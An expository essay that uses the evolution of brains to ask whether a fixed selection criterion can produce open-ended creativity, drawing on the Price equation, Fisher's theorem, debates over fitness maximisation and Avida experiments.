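# Can a Fixed Objective Produce Open-Ended Creativity? The Evolution of Brains as a Test Case

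## The dispute and its terms

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common in a population. It has worked by that one rule for roughly four billion years and has produced photosynthesis, flight and brains. Researchers in biology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree on what this history implies about whether a process with a fixed objective can be creative.

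One argument that a fixed objective can produce open-ended creativity is based on the evolution of brains. Natural selection follows a simple, unchanging rule that makes no reference to brains or anything they do, yet it produced them. So, the argument goes, maximising a fixed criterion can yield sophisticated things that nobody foresaw, and a machine that maximises a fixed score might do the same.

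Opponents of this argument fall into two camps with little in common. Some hold that evolution is creative because it has no objective. Others hold that only minds are creative, and that they are creative because they are free to revise their own aims.

### The debate of January 2025

Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who led OpenAI's Open-Endedness Team from 2020 to 2022, belongs to the first camp. His co-authored book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* argues that setting an objective ruins one's ability to reach it. He defended his view against the podcaster Liron Shapira in the Doom Debates episode *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025). Shapira set out to contest Stanley's claim that goals will not guide a superintelligent AI, but they spent much of the first hour on evolution.

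Stanley named two great open-ended processes, natural evolution and civilisation, and said that neither has a destination. He declined to call "survive and reproduce" an objective, because the first cell had already achieved it. He granted that selection improves organisms in small ways, but did not think this explains the diversity of life. Humans have less total biomass than bacteria, smaller populations and fewer offspring, so it is hard to name a measure that evolution was increasing when it produced them. He argued that much of evolution consists of lineages escaping competition by finding a new way to live, which he did not count as optimisation.

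Shapira thought evolution was optimisation. Selection keeps helpful mutations, and the result resembles an algorithm that improves a score in small steps. For example, a patch of light-sensitive cells becomes slightly more sensitive, and the animal becomes slightly more likely to survive. He asked whether genetic fitness might be an implicit objective.

They also disagreed about foresight. Suppose someone had set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC. Stanley expects the project would have failed, because ENIAC needed vacuum tubes, which came from people who were investigating interesting effects with no computer in mind. He calls vacuum tubes and other such intermediates stepping stones, meaning forms from which a later form can be reached, whether or not they resemble it. Shapira attributed the failure to a lack of intelligence, and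 supposed that a superintelligence in the nineteenth century could have skipped the tubes. Stanley replied that even a superintelligence would have to form hypotheses and test them. He did not find this reassuring, and described open-ended AI as a different kind of danger.

Stanley and Shapira never settled whether evolution has an objective, partly because Stanley used the word to mean a target not yet reached, while Shapira used it to mean whatever the process tends to increase.

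Stanley's case rests on a contrast he drew years earlier. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) described life on Earth as the output of "a single run of a single algorithm". By comparison, programs that imitate evolution mostly run for a few days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck, and even those built for variety stop producing new things. This contrast shows that such programs lack something nature has, but it doesn't show that nature's advantage comes from having no objective. Nature also has vastly more time and space, and organisms that form one another's environment. Stanley, Lehman and Soros call the source of evolution's open-endedness a mystery.

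The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, belongs to the second camp. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he observes that chess engines have improved since the 1940s because programmers found ways to confine them ever more narrowly to lines of play that lead to one immutable goal. A thinking being could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to, or abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent another game. Deutsch regards a person's objectives as ideas like any others, which the person creates and modifies while seeking understanding. He concludes that anyone who wants to build such a mind must give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

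Deutsch rejects a fixed goal inside the thinker, but he accepts that natural selection produced thinkers. He calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting up. When he considers evolving thinkers from ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might end in a static culture, but he does not say that a fixed rule of selection could never produce them.

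### Natural selection and fitness

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals in a population differ; some kinds survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment; and offspring tend to inherit the difference. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups have long legs too. After enough generations, most wolves are long-legged.

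A selection criterion is the rule a process uses to keep some variants and discard others. For the wolves, the criterion is reproduction, and they do not need to know it. Selection can change a population, but it can also keep it stable. Darwin used natural selection to explain why some plant species keep two forms of flower over many generations.

Fitness is the expected number of copies that a variant contributes to later generations, usually measured relative to its rivals. Using the expected number rather than the actual number avoids the old objection that "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and so explains nothing. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition. A fit animal may die without offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never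 break.

Counting descendants over several generations also matters. One organism's line might have two offspring per head in every generation, while another's alternates between one and three. Both average two, but every two generations the steady line multiplies by four and the fluctuating line by only three, so the steady line's lead keeps growing.

Microbiologists measure fitness directly by letting a mutant compete with its ancestor in the same flask. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, define relative fitness over one cycle of growth as

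ln(growth factor of the mutant) − ln(growth factor of the ancestor).

If the mutant multiplies a hundredfold while the ancestor multiplies fiftyfold, the difference between the natural logarithms of their growth factors is ln 2, or about 0.69. An equally common convention divides this difference by the number of generations the ancestor went through, and the two conventions can rank the same pair of mutants in opposite orders. Under any convention, the figure applies to one environment, including the other organisms in it, and predicts short-term change but does not determine the long-term outcome. High fitness is therefore a poor guide to a lineage's progress toward any particular endpoint.

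Inclusive fitness extends the count to relatives. An individual can pass on its genes by having offspring, and also by helping kin who carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours a helpful act when

br > c,

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. An animal that forgoes one offspring so that its siblings can raise three more comes out ahead, since half of three is more than one. Hamilton's accounting also strips out the extra offspring that an individual owes to help from its own relatives. Those go to the helpers' credit, and counting them again would overstate the advantage of helping.

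Biologists often say that selection makes organisms look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call this an incredibly useful approximation. Biologists disagree about whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity, though neither side's argument requires organisms to calculate anything. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the costs and benefits that an individual receives from its social partners. Wild and West answer that the replacement cannot by itself predict the direction of selection, and that the critics misread Hamilton as removing all social effects, when he removed only those peculiar to one individual's surroundings.

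### Open-endedness and creativity

Researchers define open-endedness in different ways, and the choice of definition affects what evolution can be evidence for. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several definitions from artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry. Mark Bedau required an indefinite supply of significantly new adaptations to significantly new challenges. Tim Taylor required that new forms keep evolving instead of halting at some optimal or stable position. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity.

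A system can keep producing novelty without becoming more complex. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues discuss a very simple model by Arend Hintze that generates new entities without end, although they are statistically much alike. Hardly anyone would compare it with the biosphere. Packard and colleagues therefore ask for *interesting* new kinds of entities and interactions, but they admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective.

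Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to make the idea exact by bringing in an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs or strategies. The observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for its average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

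- Novelty: for every t and every T later than t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is on its way.
- Learnability: for every T, and for any t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it at random to unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A machine that produces aircraft designs may meet both criteria for a student of engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn the principles, or for an alien who already knows all of aeronautics.

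This definition excludes trivial variety, but it makes open-endedness depend on the observer as well as the process. For example, a person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles would find the series open-ended only until their memory filled up. Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned an expanding range of tasks in a simulated world. Its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

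None of these definitions requires an open-ended process to lack an objective, though Taylor's contrast with an optimum suggests this. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program trained to win at the board game Go, as open-ended for human observers within its narrow domain. In the debate, Stanley used the term more strictly, for a process without an explicit objective. If the term is used that way, its meaning alone settles the dispute. It is more informative to define an open-ended process as one that keeps producing new kinds of things without settling on a final result, and then to find out whether a fixed criterion can drive one.

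The standard definition of creativity in psychology, as Soros and colleagues report, requires a product or process to be both novel and valuable. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, adds surprise. A recent revision adds authenticity and intentionality to separate human creativity from the artificial kind. Deutsch uses the word more narrowly still, for the conjecture and criticism by which people create explanations. Natural selection has no intentions and creates no explanations, so either restriction would exclude it whatever it produced. In the broad sense, creativity is the production of things that are both new and effective, such as an eye or a proof, whether or not anyone intended them.

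### Three meanings of "fixed objective"

A dog breeder who wants short-legged dogs has an objective in three senses. The breeder keeps the pups with the shortest legs from each litter, and this rule for keeping variants is a selection criterion. The breeder is also working towards a target, a kind of dog that does not exist yet, and could measure how far off it is. Finally, producing short-legged dogs is an agent's goal, though the agent is the breeder and not the dogs. An agent's goal is something that an individual organism or machine itself represents and acts to bring about.

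Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of breeders, but nature has no breeder, so natural selection has a criterion without a target or a goal. Stanley means targets when he says that evolution has no objective, and Deutsch means agents' goals when he says that a creative mind cannot have a fixed one. Both claims are compatible with the view that a fixed criterion produced the brain. The same distinction makes the brain much better evidence about machines whose training keeps whatever scores well than about a machine that pursues one unalterable goal in everything it does.

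The dispute also involves three separate questions, and people who answer one often write as though they had answered the others. The first is whether a fixed criterion can produce something sophisticated that nobody anticipated, which one good example would establish. The second is whether it can keep doing so. A single product, however impressive, is no evidence of this, because a process may make one remarkable thing and then stop. The third is whether the products will share the criterion that shaped them. A familiar argument in AI safety is that they will not, because evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness and humans use contraception. The online essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the premise about optimisation as a technically incorrect shorthand. Whether it is incorrect depends on what natural selection holds fixed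 while the environment keeps changing, and with it the traits that selection favours.

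## What natural selection holds fixed and what changes

A population of wolves may evolve longer legs when its prey is fast, and thicker fur when the winters turn cold. The favoured trait depends on the climate, the prey and the other wolves, but favoured traits always spread in the same way. In 1970 the geneticist George Price expressed this process as an equation. It applies to any trait in any population, so it is a good place to look for evolution's fixed objective, if evolution has one.

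### The Price equation

Give every parent in a population two numbers: z, its value for some trait, and w, the number of offspring it leaves. Price's equation is

mean(w) × Δmean(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

On the left, Δmean(z) is the change in the trait's average from the parents to their offspring, multiplied by the average number of offspring.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between offspring number and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. In *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), the biologist Andy Gardner identifies this term with selection.

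The term E(w Δz) describes transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent and the average of its offspring. This difference may come from mutation or from the conditions in which the offspring grow up. The term averages w times Δz over all parents, so parents with many offspring count for more.

In an example that ignores sexual reproduction, one wolf has legs 60 cm long and leaves one pup, while another has legs 70 cm long and leaves three. Their average leg length is 65 cm, and they leave an average of two pups each. The covariance between leg length and number of pups is the mean of the products, (60 × 1 + 70 × 3)/2 = 135, minus the product of the means, 65 × 2 = 130, which gives 5. If the pups match their parents exactly, average leg length rises by 5/2 = 2.5 cm. If scarce food makes every pup's legs 1 cm shorter than its parent's, the transmission term is −2, and the rise shrinks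 to (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 cm.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2026) derives the equation in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* from the rule for the change in a product, without assuming anything about what causes what. It holds for leg length, fur colour or the number of bristles on a fly, and it contains no preferred value of z. To learn which trait will spread, a biologist has to measure the covariance in a particular place and time. Heritable traits spread when they are associated with having more offspring, so the equation contains a selection criterion but doesn't specify a target trait value.

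### Fisher's theorem and the part it leaves out

If the trait z is fitness itself, w, the covariance becomes that of fitness with itself, which is its variance. A variance cannot be negative, so selection seems bound to increase fitness.

The geneticist R. A. Fisher published a result of this kind in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", and he ranked it with the second law of thermodynamics. In modern terms, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. That is the part of the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up the average effects of single genes. A gene's average effect is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen individual got one more copy of it.

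Many biologists read Fisher's fundamental theorem as a proof that mean fitness always rises. This interpretation fit the adaptive landscape of Fisher's rival Sewall Wright, in which height stands for mean fitness and selection drives a population up the nearest hill. Fisher rejected this reading and had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. In 1972 Price showed that the theorem is correct but covers only part of the change in mean fitness.

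The mathematician John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof. Suppose a population contains several types, and type i has share pᵢ and fitness fᵢ. Mean fitness is the sum of pᵢfᵢ, and its rate of change is

Σ fᵢ (dpᵢ/dt) + Σ pᵢ (dfᵢ/dt).

The sum on the left measures the effect of changing shares, with each type's fitness held fixed. A type's share grows at the rate (fᵢ − mean fitness) × pᵢ, so types with above-average fitness gain share and those below average lose it. Substituting this rate turns the left-hand sum into the variance in fitness, which is Fisher's result. The sum on the right measures the effect of changes in the fitnesses themselves. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero only in special cases, such as when every type's fitness is constant. Baez concludes that variance in fitness guarantees that a population's make-up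 will change, though the change may not be progress.

### Tall plants and short plants

Selection itself often changes the fitnesses of variants. Under frequency dependence, a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Fisher used this idea to explain why most species produce about as many males as females. Whenever one sex is scarce, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren. Svensson and Connallon (2018) point out in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* that although Wright's name is attached to the hill-climbing picture, he was the first to note that such selection can lower a population's mean fitness.

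Suppose a mutant in a field of short plants grows tall, so it catches more light and shades its neighbours. Let p be the share of tall plants, and assume that a tall plant bears 12 − 6p fruits and a short one bears 10 − 6p. Offspring are tall or short like their parent, and every fruit has the same chance of growing into an adult.

| Share of tall plants | Fruits per tall plant | Fruits per short plant | Mean |
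|---|---|---|---|
| near 0% | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| near 100% | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A tall plant always bears two more fruits than a short one, so tall plants spread until they fill the field. If p is the share of tall plants, the mean number of fruits per plant is 10 − 4p, which falls steadily from 10 to 6 as tall plants spread. The rule, the weather and the soil stay the same throughout. The field cannot return to the more fruitful state in which every plant is short, because a short plant among tall ones bears only four fruits while the tall ones bear six.

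When tall and short plants are equally common, tall plants bear nine fruits each and short plants seven, so tall plants supply nine of every sixteen fruits and make up 56.25% of the next generation. If the plants went on bearing nine and seven fruits, the mean would rise from 8 to 8.125. This gain of 0.125 is the part of the change that Fisher's theorem describes. Over a whole generation, it equals the variance in fitness, which is 1, divided by the mean, which is 8. But the additional tall plants also cast more shade, which reduces every plant's yield by 0.375 fruits, so the mean falls from 8 to 7.75.

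Frequency dependence can also keep both types in the population. Svensson and Connallon describe a case in which each type does better when it is rare. Suppose, for example, that the old type always has a fitness of 8 and a new type has a fitness of 10 − 4p, where p is the new type's share of the population. Mean fitness peaks at 8.25 when the new type makes up a quarter of the population. The new type's fitness is then 9, still higher than the old type's, so it keeps spreading. It stops at one half, where both types have a fitness of 8 and mean fitness has returned to its starting value.

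A fall in mean fitness need not shrink the population. If the field has room for a thousand plants, they leave one adult successor each on average, whether they bear ten fruits or six. In a model with crowding, Svensson and Connallon find that mean fitness always settles at this replacement level unless the population dies out. In any population of steady size, the average individual roughly replaces itself, so mean fitness is a poor candidate for what evolution has been increasing for four billion years.

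### A reversal in the peppered moth

Changes from outside can also reverse which traits selection favours. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, which hid them from birds. When factories blackened the cities with soot, dark moths were harder to see and became more common there. After pollution fell, light moths became the more common form again.

A gene can spread even if its advantage is small. Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives the example of a light moth in a sooty city that has 300 offspring, of which 1% survive to breed, so its fitness is 3. A gene for dark colour raises survival by a third of a percentage point, which raises fitness to 4. If the two forms start in equal numbers, the dark form makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. If the air becomes clean, the same arithmetic favours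 the light form.

Organisms can cause such reversals without any change in the weather or the air. Sotala gives another example, from a textbook, in which some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, killing competitors helps them more than making the toxin slows their growth. Once every survivor carries the antidote, the toxin no longer kills any of them, and cells that stop making it grow faster. After the toxin is gone, the antidote is wasteful too, and cells lose it. The population is then defenceless against the toxin, so a cell that makes both can spread again.

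Fisher allowed for all this. Ten pages after his theorem, he gave an equation for the total change in mean fitness, which the biologist Alan Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, has revived:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

M is mean fitness, and W is the genetic variance that drives improvement. D is the rate at which the environment gets worse for the organisms, and M/C is the drag from crowding, where C is a constant. Grafen works out a version in which the best value of a trait moves steadily, as the best thickness of fur might in a cooling climate. The population trails behind the best value, and selection grows stronger as the gap widens, until it raises mean fitness exactly as fast as the changing climate lowers it. The gap then stops growing, and the fur keeps thickening while mean fitness stays level.

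### Whether selection maximises fitness

Behavioural ecology textbooks often assume that natural selection maximises fitness, but population geneticists doubt it. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four versions of this claim. They differ in whether they concern a population's average fitness or the fitness of its individuals, and in whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves.

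| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | MAX-A: a population is at a stable rest exactly when any change in gene frequencies would lower its mean fitness | MAX-B: selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C: a population is at a stable rest exactly when every organism has the fittest form available to it | MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population towards that state |

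None of these claims implies any of the others. For example, a population might always rest on hilltops even if selection is bad at moving it there.

MAX-A and MAX-B hold in simple models with one gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and no frequency dependence. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because sexual reproduction gives offspring new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm in a new combination. Frequency dependence can also make both claims fail. In the field of plants, selection steadily lowers mean fitness until the population settles at the lowest mean in the table.

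MAX-C fits the plants better. Each tall plant is doing the best it can given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Sickle-cell anaemia is a harder case. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause anaemia. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene at a low frequency, where mean fitness is higher than with any other mixture of the two gene variants. Yet many people have no protection and a few have anaemia. The whole population cannot have exactly one copy, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none.

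In the biologist Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory", a population may make temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, as in the sickle-cell case, until a mutation removes the genetic constraint. For example, a mutant gene that protected against malaria without ever causing anaemia would spread, and the population would move on. Hammerstein argues that the final stop will be a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts this as a tenable version of MAX-C, but the theory does not establish MAX-D, because whether a population ever reaches the final stop depends on whether the right mutations turn up before the environment changes.

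In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a universal principle of maximisation that theory alone could justify. He thinks it more promising to find principles that hold under stated conditions, and then to show that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. Anyone who cites evolution as proof of what maximisation can do therefore has to prove it for each trait separately. An eye, for example, may be close to the best that its materials allow, but the general theory of selection does not guarantee that it is.

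### The case for fitness as the purpose of adaptation

Grafen and Gardner think this verdict misses what Fisher achieved. Grafen argues that Darwin described an improving process, so a mathematical version of his argument needs a way to separate the effect of selection from everything else that happens to a population. Fisher supplied one, and Grafen complains that Fisher's critics have offered no alternative. With Fisher's definitions, the theorem shows that selection improves something and identifies what it improves.

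In Gardner's example, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. Mean fitness is highest in a population of selfless individuals, so assuming that evolution maximises it gives the wrong prediction. Assuming that individuals behave as if they were trying to maximise their own fitness correctly predicts that selfishness will spread. In Gardner's view, population geneticists who showed that mean fitness can fall had refuted only the idea that adaptation serves the good of the species.

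Gardner accepts weak adaptationism, the view that selection gives organisms the appearance of design for a purpose, but considers the strong version, that organisms are optimal, plainly false. Where relatives affect one another's reproduction, he uses inclusive fitness instead of an individual's own reproduction, and he proves a version of Fisher's theorem for inclusive fitness.

Birch objects to calling Fisher's part of the change the effect of natural selection. The shade in the field comes from the spread of tall plants, which is itself natural selection. Attributing the gain of 0.125 fruits to selection and the loss of 0.375 to "the environment" therefore separates two consequences of the same process. In the field, selection cannot act without changing the environment, so Fisher's part could at best be described as what selection would do in a constant environment. Grafen also finds,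 using his own model, that Fisher's formula leaves out the increase in fitness that selection can produce by acting against both extremes of a trait.

Grafen has also tried to prove that, in populations without mutation, organisms at equilibrium behave as if they were maximising fitness. Birch replies that these proofs depend on an unusual definition of equilibrium. Under that definition, a population made up entirely of sickle-cell carriers is at equilibrium, even though half of their children will not be carriers, while the stable mixture of genes found in malarial regions is not. Grafen has conceded that his treatment of such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion".

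The two sides agree on the mathematics and that mean fitness can fall. Gardner is right that biologists can use relative fitness to predict which variant will spread, which is all a selection criterion has to do. Birch is also right that this doesn't show whether the population as a whole is getting better at anything.

Frank traces the dispute to a choice about what to hold constant. When a quantity is the product of two changing factors, its change can be split into a part due to one factor while the other is held constant, and a remainder. Fisher let gene frequencies change and held the effects of genes constant to isolate selection as a force, much as a physicist separates the effect of gravity on a moving body from that of friction. Economists who study pay gaps use the same algebra, but they are often more interested in the remainder, because it may reveal discrimination. Frank sees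 no way to resolve the disagreement between those who find such a split misleading and those who find it useful, and he recommends understanding both views.

He also draws a parallel with machine learning. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how the network's error would change if each of its adjustable numbers changed while the rest stayed fixed, and then changes them all slightly. Fisher's calculation similarly assigns each gene an effect while holding those effects constant.

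The parallel is limited, though, because a plant's fitness depends on which other plants are in the field, whereas the error of a network learning from a fixed set of examples depends only on the network and the examples. If the network learns in small enough steps, the interactions between the changes become negligible and the total error falls. But however slowly the tall plants spread, every percentage point they gain lowers the mean by 0.04 fruits.

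### Whether survival and reproduction are only a constraint

Kenneth Stanley has a different reason for denying that fitness is an objective: the first cell had already survived and reproduced. In his debate with Shapira, as quoted in *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*, he called survival and reproduction a constraint on every member of a lineage. He compared evolution to an inventor of Rube Goldberg machines, which do a trivial task in an absurdly complicated way, since all the machinery of an elephant serves "just to get another cell".

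*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares large, complex organisms with single cells, which reproduce faster and more efficiently. If reproduction were the goal, most of what people call progress in evolution would count as a step backwards.

Stanley is right that evolution has no unreached target, but reproduction is more than a constraint. A constraint is either met or not, so if reproduction were only a constraint, selection would remove only sterile organisms. In fact, selection also favours some fertile organisms over others. The short plants in the field bear at least four fruits each, but they still disappear because their neighbours bear six.

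The comparison with single cells has a similar weakness. Fitness is relative to rivals, and an elephant's rivals are other elephants, so the fact that bacteria reproduce faster doesn't show whether larger elephants once left more descendants than smaller ones. Fertility can also decline over evolutionary time even when selection favours the fitter variant in every generation, as with the tall plants, which end up with fewer fruits than the short plants bore at the start.

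Stanley's argument still counts against the view that evolution is progress along a single scale. If each generation is better only than its immediate rivals, then no such scale runs from the first cell to the elephant, and greater fitness cannot explain what the elephant has that the cell lacks.

### Whether fitness only measures the strength of selection

Sotala argues that evolution optimises for particular traits, and that fitness merely measures how strongly it does so. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. Out of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for light colour, 16 carry two copies of a gene for dark colour, and 48 carry one of each. The breeder mates all the moths with two light genes, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark genes. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of its genes, the light gene goes from 120 copies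 to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark gene goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

The breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to say that she was optimising for fitness. The two figures show how much her preference favoured the light gene. The equations stay the same if birds replace the breeder, and Sotala concludes that natural selection also selects for light or dark colour rather than for fitness. Since the favoured colour depends on accidents such as soot, he describes evolution as selecting for traits that are in an important sense chosen at random.

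The same equations describe breeding and natural selection, but they cover only who reproduced, not why. A breeder chooses a colour and breeds the moths that have it, so she could go on breeding light moths in a sooty city. In the wild nobody chooses, and whichever colour helps moths survive and breed will spread. When the soot arrived, the favoured colour changed, but the rule that variants leaving more offspring become more common did not. Someone who knew this rule, rather than thinking that selection was "for lightness", could have predicted that dark moths would spread once the soot arrived, even though the soot itself may have been an accident.

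Sotala's argument is stronger when applied to the products of selection. Selection can act on fitness only through traits that affect it, such as colours, legs and appetites. A process whose criterion is reproduction can therefore give a moth many traits that help it reproduce without giving it any representation of reproduction.

He also contrasts evolution with training a machine to classify pictures, where engineers reward the same thing throughout. A reader replying beneath Sotala's essay points to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm strengthens those that lead to a higher reward. When several programs learn by playing one another, a fixed reward can favour different behaviour at different times. For example, a tactic may beat weak opponents early in the training of a Go program such as AlphaGo. Once all the opponents have learned to defend against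 it, the tactic no longer wins, and training stops favouring it even though the reward for winning hasn't changed.

Sotala accepts that training can sometimes work like this, but he argues that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, while the bacteria first benefit from making a toxin and then from not making it. He compares the bacteria's situation to rewarding a program for winning until it wins consistently, and then rewarding it for losing.

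But selection always favoured the bacteria that left more descendants. Making the toxin helped them do that when their neighbours were defenceless and hurt them when their neighbours were immune. Two programs learning rock-paper-scissors could go through a similar cycle. While one mostly plays scissors, the other learns to play rock. Once the first switches to paper, the other has to switch to scissors. The reward for winning never changes, but each program ends up losing with a move that used to win.

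A picture classifier with a fixed set of labelled examples has a fixed criterion and fixed right answers. Programs that compete with one another also have a fixed criterion, but the right answers depend on what the other programs have learned. Natural selection is more like the competing programs, because which traits succeed depends on other organisms, as well as on physical conditions such as soot and cold winters.

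## How selection builds complex things step by step

A gene's usefulness a million years from now cannot help it spread today. This makes it hard to see how selection could assemble an eye, whose parts are of little use separately. Darwin recognised this difficulty and reasoned that complex organs evolved through many intermediate forms, each useful at the time, though not always for the same purpose.

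### Keeping, copying and reusing parts

Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, and most of them do harm or make no difference. Selection can build on them because it keeps the few that help. Suppose a structure requires five particular mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. All five occur together in only one birth in 10³⁰. But if each mutation is useful as soon as it occurs, the first appears after about a million births and spreads until almost every member of the population carries it. The second can then occur in any of them. Ignoring mutations that die out by chance, all five take about five million births, plus the time each takes to spread. Biologists call this process cumulative selection.

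The calculation assumes that every step gives an advantage, but the advantage can differ from step to step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) gives feathers as an example. According to a leading theory, feathers first evolved in dinosaurs because they helped regulate body temperature, and birds' ancestors later used them to fly. Biologists call this reuse of a part for a new function exaptation, and it explains how a stepping stone can differ so much from what it leads to.

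A part that already has a job is hard to change, because most changes make it worse at that job. Gene duplication gets around this problem. If a copying error gives an organism two copies of a gene, one can keep doing the original job while mutations alter the other.

Duplication can start with a trivial mistake. Lehman and colleagues describe one in Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A program in Avida copies itself by running a loop that copies one instruction and then checks whether it has reached the end. In some programs, a mutation added a second copying instruction to the loop, so they checked only after every two instructions. If such a program had an odd number of instructions, it missed the end and copied its whole genome a second time. The researchers had not intended the programs to be able to do this.

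### Evolving a logic function in Avida

Avida also allowed researchers to test Darwin's explanation directly, because the software records every ancestor. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, at about 0.2 errors per copy of the ancestor. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

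A program could copy itself faster by performing logic functions. It could read two strings of 32 binary digits, A and B, and output a third. If the output was correct for one of nine logic functions, the program's supply of processing time rose by the factor shown here.

| Function | The answer has a 1 wherever | Reward factor |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | A has a 0 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B do not both have a 1 | 2 |
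| AND | A and B both have a 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | A has a 1 or B has a 0 | 4 |
| OR | A or B or both have a 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | A has a 1 and B has a 0 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B both have a 0 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 32 |

The factors multiplied, so a program that performed both NOT and AND received eight times as much processing time as one that performed neither. Repeating a function earned nothing extra. NAND was the only logic operation among the 26 available instructions, so programs had to build the other functions by combining NANDs with instructions that read, moved and output data. EQU, the hardest function, takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. An answer with even one wrong digit earned nothing, so a program that had most of the instructions needed for EQU but got the answer wrong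 received no reward for EQU.

Of 50 populations that evolved under this schedule, 23 acquired EQU. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor would have been enough. The actual lines of descent took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a birth in which the offspring differed from its parent. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, a single mutation completed EQU at step 111. The resulting program had 60 instructions, and the loss of any one of 35 of them would have destroyed EQU. Simpler functions already used 22 of those 35.

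The researchers then withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, trying all 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% under the full schedule, a difference that could be due to chance. It evolved at least once under every combination, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. Finally, they ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded, and none evolved it. These populations had tried more programs than those under the full schedule, about 21 million on average against 12 million. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions.

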